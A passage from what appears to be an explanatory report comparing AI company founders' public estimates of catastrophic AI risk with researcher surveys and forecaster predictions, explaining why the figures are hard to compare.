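| Metaculus users, 2025 | 49% | The transition is not positive | 2300 | Perhaps that the transition happens |
| American adults, Oct. 2025 | 53% of people | AI destroying humanity is "likely" | None | None |

Musk's 20 percent is about 50 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction, roughly twice the researchers' median and well under half the Metaculus figure. A writer could portray him as an alarmist or an optimist by choosing which of these figures to compare his with.

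### Why 80 and 5 cannot be subtracted

Musk's 80 percent and the 5 percent median from the 2023 survey differ in almost every respect that matters for comparing them, so the 75-point gap doesn't show how far he and the researchers disagree.

| | Musk's 80% | The survey's 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Chance of a good outcome | Chance of a bad outcome |
| Event | The alternative is "annihilation" | Extinction or disempowerment |
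| Condition | He expects superhuman AI within a few years | Respondents may doubt that it will ever arrive |
| Statistic | One person's belief | The middle of 1,321 answers |
| Date | February 2025 | October 2023 |
| Setting | An aside on a podcast | A private questionnaire |

The gap between Musk's figure and the survey results depends on how they are compared, even when nobody changes their mind. Restating his figure as a 20 percent chance of a bad outcome reduces the gap from 75 points to 15. Using the newer survey reduces it to 10, and then using the mean instead of the median reduces it to less than 2.

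Arithmetic can't make the other lines comparable. If Musk meant literal extinction, his event is narrower than the survey's, so his figure for the survey's event should be higher than 20%. If he meant bad outcomes in general, it should probably be lower.

It makes more sense to look at the share of researchers who gave a higher figure than the founder did. In the newest wave of the survey, 49 percent answered below 10 percent and 26 percent answered 25 percent or more. If the questions were the same, Musk's 20 percent would make him more worried than about half of the researchers and less worried than about a quarter.

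### Whose judgement counts

Even if every group had answered exactly the same question, it would be unclear whose answer to trust more. AI researchers understand the technology, but in 2023 they expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in the best mathematics journals, and it took about three. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting. Superforecasters were even worse at predicting AI progress. Founders were the best at it, but they also have the most to gain from what people believe.

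The researcher surveys may also underrepresent the people nearest the founders. Portfolio reports that Grace's team thinks this is probably true of researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the team found its names. In 2023, researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher risk figures. This may be because thinking about the danger makes people worry, or because people who are already worried think about it more.

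The probability people give a risk also doesn't measure how much they worry about it. Portfolio reports that in another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. That is compatible with Grace's results, because someone can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about fake videos. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers, 30 percent of whom found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. "Very plausible" and "major risk" can't be turned into odds.

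The setting also matters. Grace's respondents answered in private, with no share price to protect, and could read the exact wording before they replied. Founders usually answer within seconds, in front of a crowd. On the other hand, many founders have thought about the question for a decade, while a researcher working through a long questionnaire may have given it a minute. Tournament participants had time and privacy from the press, and they still disagreed by a factor of eight. More careful thought makes an answer a better guide to what a person believes, but it doesn't seem to produce agreement.

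### Restating a founder's figure in the survey's terms

Amodei's 25 percent is the best figure to compare directly with Grace's first question, because neither has a deadline or a condition, and he later called such figures unconditional. He has also used wording closer to the survey's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him giving a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That remark is probably the source of the range reporters often attribute to him.

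The restatement assumes that Amodei would have given the same figure on a questionnaire he filled in alone as he gave on stage. It also assumes that neither he nor the researchers changed their views much between December 2024 and September 2025, and that he and they had a similar time period in mind.

The fourth assumption affects the result most. Amodei's bad outcomes probably include dictatorships that use AI and attacks with biological weapons, and some of those would not permanently disempower humanity. No one knows how he divides his 25 points, so the calculation uses Ana's invented numbers. She assigns 12 of her 20 points of catastrophe, or 60 percent, to extinction or permanent loss of control. Applying that share to Amodei's 25 points gives 15 percent. If only 40 percent of his bad outcomes meet the survey's definition, the figure is 10 percent, and if all of them do, it is 25 percent.

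At 15 percent, Amodei would be above the median researcher's 10 percent and a little below the mean of 18.3 percent. Any estimate from 10 to 25 percent would put him between the middle of the field and its most worried quarter. This suggests that his public estimate is not extreme for someone who works in AI, and only a large error in the assumptions or a strong bias in who answered the survey would change that conclusion.

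The same exercise fails for Musk. If only annihilation counts, his answer is 10 to 20 percent, close to the researchers' median or somewhat above it. But he also expects humans to lose control within ten years, and if that counts as permanent and severe disempowerment, his answer would have to be above 50 percent.

Huang's zero can't be compared directly with the survey by Grace's team either, because the survey set no deadline as early as 2030. The closest match is LEAP's forecast for 2030, which is 0.08 percent if progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid, for an event much broader than the end of the world. This suggests that he is close to the experts about the next four years and disagrees with them about what follows.

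Being close to the middle of a survey doesn't make a founder right, partly because the researchers' answers are not fully independent of his. By December 2024 Musk had been saying 10 to 20 percent in public for months. Kauk put Grace's first question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and their median answer was 10 percent. The middle 90 percent of the models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0 to 70. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18 percent of their explanations. Kauk thinks they are probably repeating an average of what people have written, in which case their agreement adds no new evidence. A chatbot asked to check a founder's number may therefore repeat the survey results, and perhaps the founder's own statements.
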